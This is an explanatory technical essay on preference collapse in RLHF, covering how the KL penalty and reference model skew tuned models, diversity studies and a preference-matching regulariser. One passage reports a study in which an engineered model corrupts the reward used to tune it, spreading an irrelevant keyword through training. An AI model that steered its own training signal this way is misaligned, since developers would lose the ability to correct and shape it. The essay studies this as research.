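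These results undermine the standard that a policy should match the population's preferences, as well as the idea of a perfect reward. A model that gives coffee more often than tea, and tea more often than water, must give coffee more often than water. A policy's probabilities therefore can't form a cycle, so no policy can match every pairwise preference of a population whose preferences do.

Cyclic preferences don't remove the reference model's bias. In the cycle of three drinks, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so tuning would not change a reference model that suggests coffee 80% of the time and the other two drinks 10% each. Xiao and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward model would not be enough to remove the bias, so their argument still holds if no reward model can be perfect. But there would then be no exact target against which to measure the bias.

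Liu and colleagues' paper on cycles shares three of its five authors, including Xiao, with the original preference collapse paper, but it describes the problem differently. Liu and colleagues write that RLHF can cause preference collapse "unless regularized", and their comparison concerns the limit in which the weight on the KL penalty goes to zero. The problem in that limit is that the model always gives the response the majority prefers, not that the reference model's bias survives the penalty.

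### Explanations that blame the reward model

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) attributes the loss of minority views to using a single reward for everyone. It presents an impossibility result for populations whose groups have different preferences, and argues that standard RLHF fits the majority group's preferences and gives no weight to the minority's.

In the simplest case, a single reward doesn't erase the minority's preference by itself. Tuning with β at 1 and a reference model that favours neither drink preserves a 70/30 split. The minority's preference disappears only if a small β or a biased reference model pushes the split further towards the majority. However, the single reward does lose the information about who wants tea, so the model can't give each group its own drink.

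If pooling everyone's preferences were the whole problem, the tuned model should usually give the response that the majority prefers. With a biased reference model, it can usually give the response the reference favours even if most people prefer the other one, which would be hard to explain by pooling alone.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes one way a model can corrupt the reward used to tune it. Labellers compare responses the model wrote, and their choices show which response they preferred but not why. If the model's better responses also tend to share an irrelevant trait, the reward model may learn to reward that trait.

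The researchers tested this on a model they had trained to combine good answers with a particular keyword. The keyword appeared in about 19% of its responses before preference training and nearly all afterwards, with both PPO and DPO. In pairs of responses with similar content, the new reward model scored the one with the keyword higher 77% of the time.

Another experiment by Hahm and colleagues suggests that a better reward model may not remove the bias. They took four outside reward models, each of which preferred responses without the keyword, slightly or strongly, when the content was similar. They then sampled several responses from the engineered model and kept the one with the highest score. The keyword still became more common as the number of samples grew, because the reward models were picking the better answers and the engineered model rarely wrote a good answer without the keyword.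 The effect disappeared when they made the answers with and without the keyword about equally good.

Training with a corrupted reward raised the keyword's frequency even in two ordinary models, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the engineered model's, although the models and stopping rules also differed. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the problem arises in normal training.

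In this case, the reference model's habits spread because of a real difference in quality, even when the reward models did not score the habit itself more highly. This effect is separate from the tilt, which preserves the reference model's ratio between two equally good responses. A perfect reward model prevents neither effect, because both depend on which responses the reference model tends to write.

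Repairing one fault in a reward model can make others worse. Lamparth and colleagues penalised long responses while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. They prove that an evaluator can't use scores on a fixed set of responses to distinguish a real repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. They recommend examining the responses that the policy generates after training with the repaired reward.

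## How much of the skew in trained models comes from the reference model

The log-odds rule gives the policy that maximises the training objective, but real training can produce a different policy. Many tuned models give skewed answers, and a biased reference model is only one possible cause. Others are a small β, the raters' tastes and the way training proceeds.

### The survey result from 2023

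One observation behind the theory came from opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer letter with the share of people who chose it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned with RLHF, typically gave one option a probability above 99%. For instance, it gave more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden. Each answer is a single letter, so differences in length or phrasing can't explain the result.

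Santurkar and colleagues then checked whether text-davinci-003 had settled on some group's most common answer. They exaggerated each political group's distribution of answers until it was concentrated on that answer. Of the models tested, only text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated distributions for liberals and moderates. OpenAI's untuned davinci model represented the American public better than text-davinci-003 did.

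Either a very one-sided reference model or a small β could produce such answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that open-instruct, a current training codebase, fixes β at 0.05. At that value, if the rewards are on the log-odds scale, a 56% majority for one answer raises its share in the tuned model above 99%, even when the reference model favours neither answer. The first RLHF work on language models instead set a target for the divergence and used a controller to adjust β until the policy reached it, so the amount of sharpening depended on how far the developers let the policy move.

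The option a model settles on is better evidence of the cause than the 99% figure, because a small β can't by itself favour a minority's view. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose views OpenAI's tuned models reflected best, such as liberal and well-educated people, match the demographics that OpenAI reported for its InstructGPT labellers. A sharpened version of the labellers' majority view would therefore fit the data. But labellers also wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so the reference model may have leaned the same way before any reward was applied. The survey compared finished models, so it can't separate these explanations.

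### Variety before and after tuning

The 2023 result concerns one old model, and newer ones differ widely. In the survey experiment described earlier, Skobelev and colleagues found that three of four instruction-tuned models repeated their answers too often. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, repeated them 0.99 to 1.10 times as often as people did, depending on the survey. The larger Qwen3.5-4B repeated them 1.6 to 2.0 times as often. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, while two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Tuning evidently doesn't always leave a model with too little variety.

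A model can have the right amount of variety in its answers and still favour the wrong ones. Across the four models, matching people's responses for a typical question and demographic group would have meant moving between 32% and 76% of the model's probability to other answers. Even the model with almost perfect variety fell within this range. A measure of repetition would therefore miss much of what the theory predicts, because the reference model's bias can put probability on the wrong answer without making the trained model more repetitive.

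Finding out which training step narrows a model's output requires comparing the same model at successive steps. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) does this with LLaMA 7B, trained to summarise Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, the researchers drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and 16 from the model after RLHF. The RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short outputs better than long ones.

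Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's on the first two measures, whereas the RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. This suggests that the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety between posts, and that something about the reinforcement learning contributes to it.

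The narrowing doesn't always happen at the same stage of training. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, in which some families of models lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that, in a controlled pipeline, supervised and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

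The drop in variety during preference training is a poor measure of the reference model's influence, because a skew the reference model already has doesn't show up as a drop. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 95% of the time, people are evenly divided, and the tuned model still suggests coffee 95% of the time. The entire skew comes from the reference model, yet tuning changed nothing, so the absence of a drop is no evidence against a tilt in the reference model. If tuning turns a 60/40 reference model into a 95/5 policy, most of the skew comes from the reward, a small β or the training process, so a large drop is only weak evidence for such a tilt.

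### What happened when researchers changed β

Changing β while keeping the reference model and the reward fixed is a more direct test. Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, then raised it to try to recover some of the supervised model's variety. Performance fell, as they expected, but the variety of summaries for a single post also fell.

The formula for the tuned policy allows diversity to fall as β rises, but only over a limited range. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses, and the reference model gives that response 20% of the time. The tuned policy gives it 58% of the time when β is 0.5, 37% when β is 1 and 28% when β is 2. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 49% to 47% and then to 40%, because a stronger penalty pulls the policy towards a one-sided reference model. In the summarisation experiment, however, the reference model was more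 varied than the tuned one. A large enough β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference model, so the optimal policy's diversity would eventually have to rise again as β increased. Either Kirk and colleagues did not raise β far enough to see this, or training did not reach the optimum.

The most informative sweep of β uses tasks with checkable answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. In PantryPlan, for example, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that must meet nutritional limits. In MathIR, it solves an algebra problem, and different sequences of steps count as different solutions. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it used, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety.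 They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

Every correct answer earns the same reward, so the correct solutions should keep the reference model's proportions at every β. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, using the model before training as the reference.

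In PantryPlan, the untrained model's variety was 91%, the score of a model that chooses evenly among about 11 solutions. With β at 0.3, variety after training was 93%, which agrees well with the formula. With no penalty, it fell to about zero. The table compares the penalty with a method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose. Their method has no penalty and instead keeps retraining the model on one stored example of each solution it has found. A problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

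| Training method | PantryPlan variety | PantryPlan solved | MathIR variety | MathIR solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 93% | 83% | 10% | 21% |
| Stored examples | 56% | 80% | 4% | 82% |

In PantryPlan, the penalty preserved more variety than the stored examples did, without reducing correctness. In MathIR, models trained with the penalty left most of the problems unsolved. d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the untrained model's variety in three domains. On average across those domains, models trained with the penalty solved fewer problems than models trained with their own method at the same level of variety.

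The reference model's own success rate probably explains much of the difference between the two domains. Under Dymetman's rule, a β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. A reference model that is right 30% of the time can then reach 92%, but one that is right 1% of the time can reach only 22%. A strong penalty therefore sacrifices little accuracy when the reference model already succeeds fairly often by several routes, but much more when it rarely succeeds.

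### Collapse with no penalty

According to the formula, variety among correct answers should be the same for any β above zero, but in their sweep d'Aliberti and colleagues found that smaller values preserved less variety. Training with a weak penalty must therefore have ended away from the optimum. This may be partly because methods of this kind often don't optimise the written objective exactly, as Shah and colleagues showed. D'Aliberti and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve the penalty.

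The training algorithm can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, so it reinforces common answers more often. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each correct answer beats it by 0.5. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, the average update raises A's score in proportion to 0.3 × 0.5 and B's in proportion to 0.2 × 0.5. A's lead therefore grows, although the two solutions are equally good. A also becomes more common in the next batch of samples, which widens the gap further. Once B is rare, most batches contain few or no examples of it for the algorithm to reinforce.

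A KL penalty counteracts this drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference model's proportions, so it protected minority solutions in these experiments. Training without the penalty reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of problem and three training algorithms on the larger Qwen2.5-3B. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

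This kind of collapse can happen without a KL penalty or a human rater, so a narrow model is not in itself evidence that either caused the narrowing. The original model still matters because it gives one solution an early lead. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different answers, and that pooling two models' answers covers more solutions than using either model alone. If the tasks or the rewards determined which answer a model collapses onto, two models would more often collapse onto the same one. The original model can therefore influence the outcome as the starting point for training even when β is zero, so removing the penalty removes only part of that model's influence.

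Recent commercial models also give a narrow range of answers on these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right all 1,024 times, but in 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem, both answers used the same colouring. None of the seven commercial models tested averaged more than 1.5 effective solutions, on problems with up to 355 solutions. These figures cover only the finished models, so they can't be used to determine what narrowed the answers.

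### Raters who prefer typical text

A rival explanation is that the skew comes from the preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people favour familiar text. In Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators tend to choose the response to which an untuned language model assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned their choices perfectly would therefore also reward typical text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this that this kind of collapse comes from the data and is not purely algorithmic.

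The two accounts are compatible, and a simple model shows how their effects add up. Let the reward be the sum of a response's quality, u(y), and a bonus for typicality, t · ln π_ref(y), where t measures how much raters care about typicality. (This treats the reference model's probabilities as a fair guide to what raters find familiar.) Putting that reward into the formula for the tuned policy gives

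ln π_tuned(y) = (1 + t/β) · ln π_ref(y) + u(y)/β + a constant

The 1 comes from the KL penalty, and t/β comes from the raters. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference model splits 80/20 between them, and t is 0.5.

| β | Weight from the penalty | Weight from the raters | Tuned share of the typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 99.98% |

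The KL penalty accounts for two-thirds of the total weight on the reference model's probabilities when β is 1, but only a sixth when β is 0.1. If raters even moderately prefer typical text, most of the skew in a model tuned with a small β would come from the reward. It would still look exactly like an inherited bias, because the tuned model would exaggerate whatever the reference model favoured.

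Whether the raters' contribution to the skew is a fault depends on the standard. If people really prefer typical text, a policy that matches their preferences should give the typical response 67% of the time in this example, as often as raters choose it. Xiao and colleagues would count only the excess over 67% as algorithmic bias. Someone who thinks raters pick familiar text because it is easier to read, rather than because it serves them better, would want to correct the 67% too. Removing the reference model from the objective would not correct it, because the typicality bonus would still be in the reward.

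*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, rather than for a single joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, training did not entirely remove the less typical jokes, even though the ordinary prompt fails to bring them out.

An independent test suggests that asking a model to state probabilities may matter less than asking it for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalised sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a question. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for the verbalised sampling prompt. At the same limit, adding probabilities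 to an otherwise similar prompt helped in three of four comparisons and hurt in the other.

Neither result shows what caused the narrowing. Asking for a list changes the task, and a model can write a varied list whether its tendency to give the same answer each time it is asked for one came from raters, the reference model or the training process.

### Too little data or the wrong target

Developers also need to know whether more data would help. In an appendix on preference training, Skobelev and colleagues split the error in a model's variety into two parts. Their measure is the collision probability, C, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If p is the distribution that people want, π* is the policy that maximises the objective and π̂ is the policy that training actually produces, then on average

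C(π̂) − C(p) = [C(π̂) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(p)]

The first bracket is estimation error in a broad sense, including error from too few comparisons, a limited network and incomplete training. It can shrink as these improve. The second bracket is error built into the objective, so collecting more data does not change it.

In the familiar example, people prefer coffee by 70/30, the reference model suggests it 80% of the time and β is 1. The collision probability is 0.58 for people and 0.82 for the optimal policy, which suggests coffee 90% of the time, so the objective contributes an error of about 0.24. If training stops when the policy suggests coffee 85% of the time, the collision probability is 0.75. The estimation error is then −0.08, which reduces the total error to 0.17. Training to the optimum would remove the estimation error but raise the total error to about 0.24.

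The objective's contribution to the skew can also be negative. If the reference model suggests coffee only 30% of the time, the optimal policy is evenly split and has a collision probability of 0.50, less than the 0.58 for people. The reference model's bias makes this policy more diverse than it should be. Skobelev and colleagues therefore write that whether the optimum is too concentrated depends on the reward, the reference model and the target. They say they do not establish that it is, and they describe the equation as an accounting identity, not an experimental result.

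Their experiments instead measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning on answers that people gave. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human rate of repetition on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model more repetitive. Qwen3.5-2B's answers to the General Social Survey were almost exactly as varied as people's at the start, but at its worst it repeated answers 2.2 times as often as people did, before further data corrected it. A developer who sees a model give too narrow a range of answers after a little fine-tuning might therefore blame the method when the problem is too little data.

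These results weaken the claim that language models are inevitably narrow. They don't show how much variety would remain after further training with a reward and a KL penalty, because none of the four models was trained that way after the survey fine-tuning.

### What the evidence can attribute to the reference model

The PantryPlan result is the best evidence that a KL penalty makes a trained model keep its reference model's proportions. The reference model in that experiment was broad, and its variety was worth keeping. The penalty should preserve an unwanted bias just as well, but the experiment didn't test this because its reference model had none. The experiment also included no human preferences to compare with the result.

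For opinions, the argument that the reference model contributes to the skew is still mostly mathematical. The histograms of reference shares describe models before tuning, while the survey of text-davinci-003 describes a model after it. The skew in that model could come from a biased reference model, a small β applied to the majority view of its labellers, or both, so the 99% figure does not measure the reference model's effect.

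A decisive experiment would vary the reference model and hold the reward fixed, on questions with one-word answers. It would also separate the starting model from the model the penalty ties it to, which are normally the same. For example, the reward could encode a 70% preference for coffee, with β set to 1, and a developer could fine-tune one model to suggest coffee 80% of the time and another to suggest it 20% of the time.

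| Training starts from | The penalty ties the policy to | Coffee's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 80% model | 80% model | 90% |
| 80% model | 20% model | 37% |
| 20% model | 80% model | 90% |
| 20% model | 20% model | 37% |

If the trained models came close to these shares, the penalty would be responsible. If the result instead depended on the starting model, the training process would be the main cause, and a different regulariser would help less than the theory suggests. Because the reward is the same in all four runs, raters' taste for typical text could not explain a difference between them. None of the experiments described here has this design, so how much the reference model contributes to the opinions of real tuned models remains unknown.

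## The regulariser that matches preferences, and its test

A reward that cancelled the reference model's influence would misrepresent people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues instead keep the reward and replace the KL penalty. They start from the policy that matches those preferences and derive the regulariser (a penalty or bonus added to the reward) that would make it optimal. This regulariser is a bonus for variety that doesn't involve a reference model. Used alone, it made one of their models write gibberish, so the version they recommend brings back part of the reference model.

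### Deriving the regulariser

Suppose a prompt has k possible responses with rewards r₁ to r_k, and the policy gives them probabilities π₁ to π_k. The objective is

Σ πᵢ · [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)]

where R is the unknown regulariser. To maximise this while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, Xiao and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The derivative for each response must then satisfy

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) + λ = 0

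The matching policy has to solve these equations. Its probabilities are proportional to e^r, so each reward equals ln πᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Substituting this removes the rewards:

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + a constant

Differentiating once more removes the constant and gives what Xiao and colleagues call the preference matching differential equation:

π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

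The first two terms are the second derivative of π · R(π), so that second derivative equals −1/π. Integrating twice gives π · R(π) = −π · ln π + C₁ · π + C₂, and dividing by π gives the answer:

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The differentiation step assumes that the equation holds with the same constant for every probability between 0 and 1. This is justified when there are three or more responses, because for any two probabilities there is a third small enough to occur in a distribution with either of them. With exactly two responses, the constant only has to be the same at π and 1 − π, so some other regularisers would also work. This exception hardly matters for language models, which have far more than two possible responses.

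The constants have no effect on training because their average over the policy's responses is the same for every policy. The C₁ term averages to C₁. In the C₂/π term, the policy's probability cancels, so each response contributes C₂, for a total of k · C₂. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues set C₁ to minus the average reward, which keeps the numbers small.

The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the policy's entropy, so the new objective is the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. With rewards of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea, a 50/50 policy scores 1.12, a 70/30 policy 1.21 and a 90/10 policy 1.09. The 70/30 policy, which matches people's preferences, scores highest.

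Setting the derivatives to zero only finds candidates for the maximum. To confirm that the matching policy is the maximum, we can repeat the algebra that produced the tuned policy, leaving out π_ref and setting β to 1. Reward plus entropy then equals ln Σ e^r minus the policy's KL divergence from the matching policy, so no other policy reaches the maximum.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy bonuses to rewards, usually with a weight tuned for performance. Xiao and colleagues say their objective needs no tuning, because any weight other than 1 sharpens or flattens people's preferences. But a weight of 1 is right only if the rewards are on the log-odds scale.

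They also justify the entropy bonus in a way that doesn't depend on matching preferences. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy is also the best policy against an adversary who can change the rewards within a limit. The adversary would cut the reward of whichever response the policy gives the most probability, so a policy that spreads its probability loses less.

### Where the KL penalty fails the condition

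The KL penalty depends on the response itself as well as the probability the policy gives it. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeat the derivation with a separate regulariser for each response. C₂ can now vary between responses, because the sum of its values still doesn't depend on the policy. C₁ must be the same for all responses to a prompt.

Written in this form, the KL penalty is

−β · ln π(y) + β · ln π_ref(y)

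The first term has the right weight only if β is 1. The second term replaces C₁, but it varies between responses unless the reference model makes them all equally likely. It favours responses that are more likely under the reference model, which is the tilt in the log-odds rule.

A KL penalty towards a uniform distribution does meet the condition when β is 1. Xiao and colleagues suggest it might be useful when there are few possible responses, as in a multiple-choice question with four options. A uniform distribution over all strings of tokens would put almost all of its probability on gibberish.

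### Other ways to measure distance

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. To define one, we choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference model's responses. Choosing f(u) = u · ln u gives the usual KL divergence, f(u) = −ln u gives the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped (the "forward" KL), and f(u) = ½(u − 1)² gives a form of the chi-squared divergence.

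Developers already have reasons to use these alternatives. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to several of them, including the forward KL. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the chi-squared divergence to counter over-optimisation, in which a policy gets worse as it exploits an imperfect reward model. This is a different problem from matching people's preferences.

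The same method with a multiplier gives the optimal policy for any such penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f's derivative, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops a general theory of these penalties. According to Papernotes' summary, its version of the formula requires that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero.

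Xiao and colleagues give a formula for comparing two responses under any f-divergence, but it leaves out λ. This is harmless for the usual KL divergence, because (f′)⁻¹ is then an exponential and λ becomes a common factor that cancels in the comparison. λ doesn't cancel for other divergences.

With the chi-squared penalty, for example, the second factor is 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β, where λ is the average reward under the reference model. If the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time and β is 1, λ is 0.68 and the optimal policy suggests coffee 94% of the time. Without λ, the formula gives 88%. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves preferences and the optimal policy's 94% unchanged, but the formula without λ then gives 85%.

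λ also depends on the rewards of all the other responses. Under most f-divergences, adding water to the menu can therefore change the ratio of coffee to tea, which never happens under the usual KL penalty. So no two-response formula can be exact in general.

The main conclusion is still true after the correction. Two responses with equal rewards have the same second factor whatever λ is, so the ratio of their probabilities matches the reference model's under every divergence for which the formula holds. The next table shows the optimal policy's coffee share, calculated with λ, when 70% of people prefer coffee and β is 1.

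| Penalty | Reference share 50% | Reference share 80% | Reference share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| Forward KL | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| Chi-squared | 71% | 94% | 34% |

Changing the divergence has much less effect than changing the reference model. Of the three divergences, only the usual KL gives exactly 70% with an unbiased reference model.

Unlike the usual KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty can erase a preference completely. Its second factor becomes negative when a response's reward is far enough below the average, and the optimal policy then gives that response zero probability. The conditions in Papernotes' summary exclude this case. If the reference model gives tea and coffee equal probability and β is 1, the policy never suggests tea once more than 88% of people prefer coffee, although a matching policy would still suggest it to about one person in eight.

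### Other models of preference

Xiao and colleagues also try to extend their regulariser to preference models that replace e^r with another increasing function, g(r). The proof in the May 2024 version of their paper assumes that each reward equals g⁻¹(π) plus a constant shared by all responses. This is true when g is the exponential, but not in general.

For example, suppose g(r) = r and the rewards are 7 for coffee and 3 for tea, so that 70% of people prefer coffee. The extended formula gives the regulariser −π/2, and the objective is highest when the policy always suggests coffee, instead of 70% of the time. If we divide both rewards by ten, people's preferences stay the same, but the optimum becomes 70% coffee and 30% tea.

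The extension therefore seems to work only if g(r) adds up to 1 over all the responses. With the exponential, adding a constant to every reward can always make the sum 1 without changing the optimum. With other functions, developers would have to compute the sum over every possible response and rescale the rewards, which isn't feasible for a language model. The main result doesn't depend on this extension.

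### Why the pure version breaks on text

The entropy bonus rewards varied nonsense as much as varied opinions. After training OPT-1.3B with it, Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,344 on 12,500 test samples. A model that gave each of its 50,272 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,272.

Llama-2-7B's perplexity was only 7.15, but some of its output was poor. One answer broke off after three words, another gave the same sentence twice to explain why birds migrate, and a third sample repeated the word "thank" over and over.

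Xiao and colleagues' explanation, the huge number of meaningless strings, fits OPT-1.3B's output better than Llama-2-7B's. If meaningless strings dominated the optimal policy, its output would look like random tokens and hardly ever repeat one word. Llama-2-7B's repetition looks more like a fault in the training process. Its low perplexity also doesn't show that the pure objective is safe for larger models. Llama-2-7B too has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a huge number of meaningless strings, so its training probably stopped far from the optimum.

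### Using the reference model as a filter

The remedy, conditional preference matching, aims to match preferences only among meaningful responses. Those responses keep the regulariser −ln π(y). For the others it becomes −ln(π(y)/ε), and a small ε heavily penalises giving them any probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r for meaningful responses and to ε · e^r for the others. As ε approaches zero, so does the probability of the meaningless responses, and the probabilities of the meaningful ones match people's preferences.

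A program still has to decide which responses are meaningful. Xiao and colleagues use the reference model for this, accepting a response if its reference probability is at least a threshold, α. They also replace ε with π_ref(y), because a very small ε makes training harder. The regulariser is then

- −ln π(y), if π_ref(y) is at least α
- −ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), if π_ref(y) is below α

The second line is the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. Above the threshold, the reference model does not affect the ratio between responses, while below it each response keeps its full reference weight.

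Suppose people like coffee, tea and water equally, the model answers in one word, and α is 0.1. A matching policy would suggest each drink a third of the time.

| Drink | Reference model | Standard RLHF, β = 1 | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 80% | 80% | 49.8% |
| Tea | 19% | 19% | 49.8% |
| Water | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

The filter corrects the balance between coffee and tea but makes water less likely than under standard RLHF. Coffee's weight rises from 0.8 to 1 and tea's from 0.19 to 1, while water's stays at 0.01, so water's share of the total falls by half. In general, relaxing the penalty on common responses lowers the probability of rare ones.

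This matters because preference collapse mainly affects responses that the reference model rarely gives. In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred a response with a reference share of 1%, and standard RLHF raised that share to only 1.5%. With α at 0.1, conditional matching leaves it at 1.5%. The theorem behind the method is correct, but it guarantees matching only among the responses that pass the filter.

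Lowering α to 0.01 would accept "water" and is a reasonable fix for one-word answers, but in longer text a threshold on the probability of a whole response can't separate sense from nonsense. A readable 100-token answer at one nat per token has a reference probability of e^−100. Five tokens of gibberish at 10 nats per token have a probability of e^−50, so any threshold low enough to accept the readable answer would also accept the gibberish.

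### What the threshold probably applies to

Xiao and colleagues tested α at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These values make little sense as thresholds for whole responses. At most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 10% or more. A 100-token answer would reach 10% only if the reference model gave its tokens an average probability of about 98%. Almost every real answer would fall below the threshold, so training would be nearly the same as standard RLHF.

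But the trained models differed greatly from those Xiao and colleagues trained with standard RLHF. The most likely explanation is that their program compared α with the probability of each token. A token that is likely under the reference model would then receive the entropy bonus, and an unlikely one would receive the KL penalty.

If so, the optimal policy is proportional to e^r times the reference probabilities of a response's *unlikely* tokens. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because responses would still have different reference weights. If α is 0.1 and one of two equally popular answers has an extra token with a reference probability of 5%, that answer would be 20 times less likely than the other. A 70/30 preference changes the ratio by a factor of only 2.3.

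Unlikely tokens also account for most of a typical text's improbability. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 70 tokens in an answer and 5% to each of the other 30. The answer's log-probability is about −105, and the likely tokens contribute only −16 of that. A per-token filter would remove only the likely tokens' contribution and leave the rest of the reference model's influence in place.

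The rule could still help at the word that decides between two opinions. If the reference model gives "coffee" 80% and "tea" 20% at that point, both words pass a threshold of 0.1 and the rule removes the bias between them. At a threshold of 0.3, only "coffee" passes, so the rule raises its weight to 1 but leaves "tea" at 0.2. The odds in favour of coffee then increase from 4:1 to 5:1.

### The experiments

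All the training results here come from the paper's first version (May 2024). Xiao and colleagues used a public dialogue dataset derived from HH-RLHF, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each with a reward model of the same architecture, and followed the standard settings of DeepSpeed-Chat, an open training framework.

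Their theory requires β to be 1, but they also tried 0.1 and 0.5. For conditional matching, they divided the rewards by β and kept the weight on entropy at 1. β therefore corrected for the scale of the reward model, and the method still involved some tuning in practice.

The main score is the preference matching (PM) divergence. For each test prompt, the researchers generated two responses and calculated how the policy's probability splits between them. They calculated the reward model's split with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. The score is the KL divergence of the policy's split from the reward model's split, averaged over prompts, so zero means a perfect match.

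| Model | β | Standard RLHF | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 1.62 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 24% |

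Conditional matching had a lower (better) score than standard RLHF in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the improvement depended on the settings. The 29% to 41% improvement reported in the abstract is for the best combination of α and β for each model. At the other values of β, even the best α reduced the score by only 13% to 26%.

### How close the models came to matching

The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the reward model's splits are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, roughly as Xiao and colleagues describe them, a policy that ignores the rewards and gives all the probability to one response in each pair would score 1.00. A policy that splits every pair 50/50 would score 0.31.

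By this rough measure, standard RLHF on OPT-1.3B is slightly worse than picking one response blindly. The best conditional result, 0.68, is about halfway between the two baselines. Every score for Llama-2-7B is above 1, with or without the new regulariser. The real baselines would be higher if the reward model's splits were more extreme than assumed here, but the trained policies were evidently far from matching the reward model's preferences.

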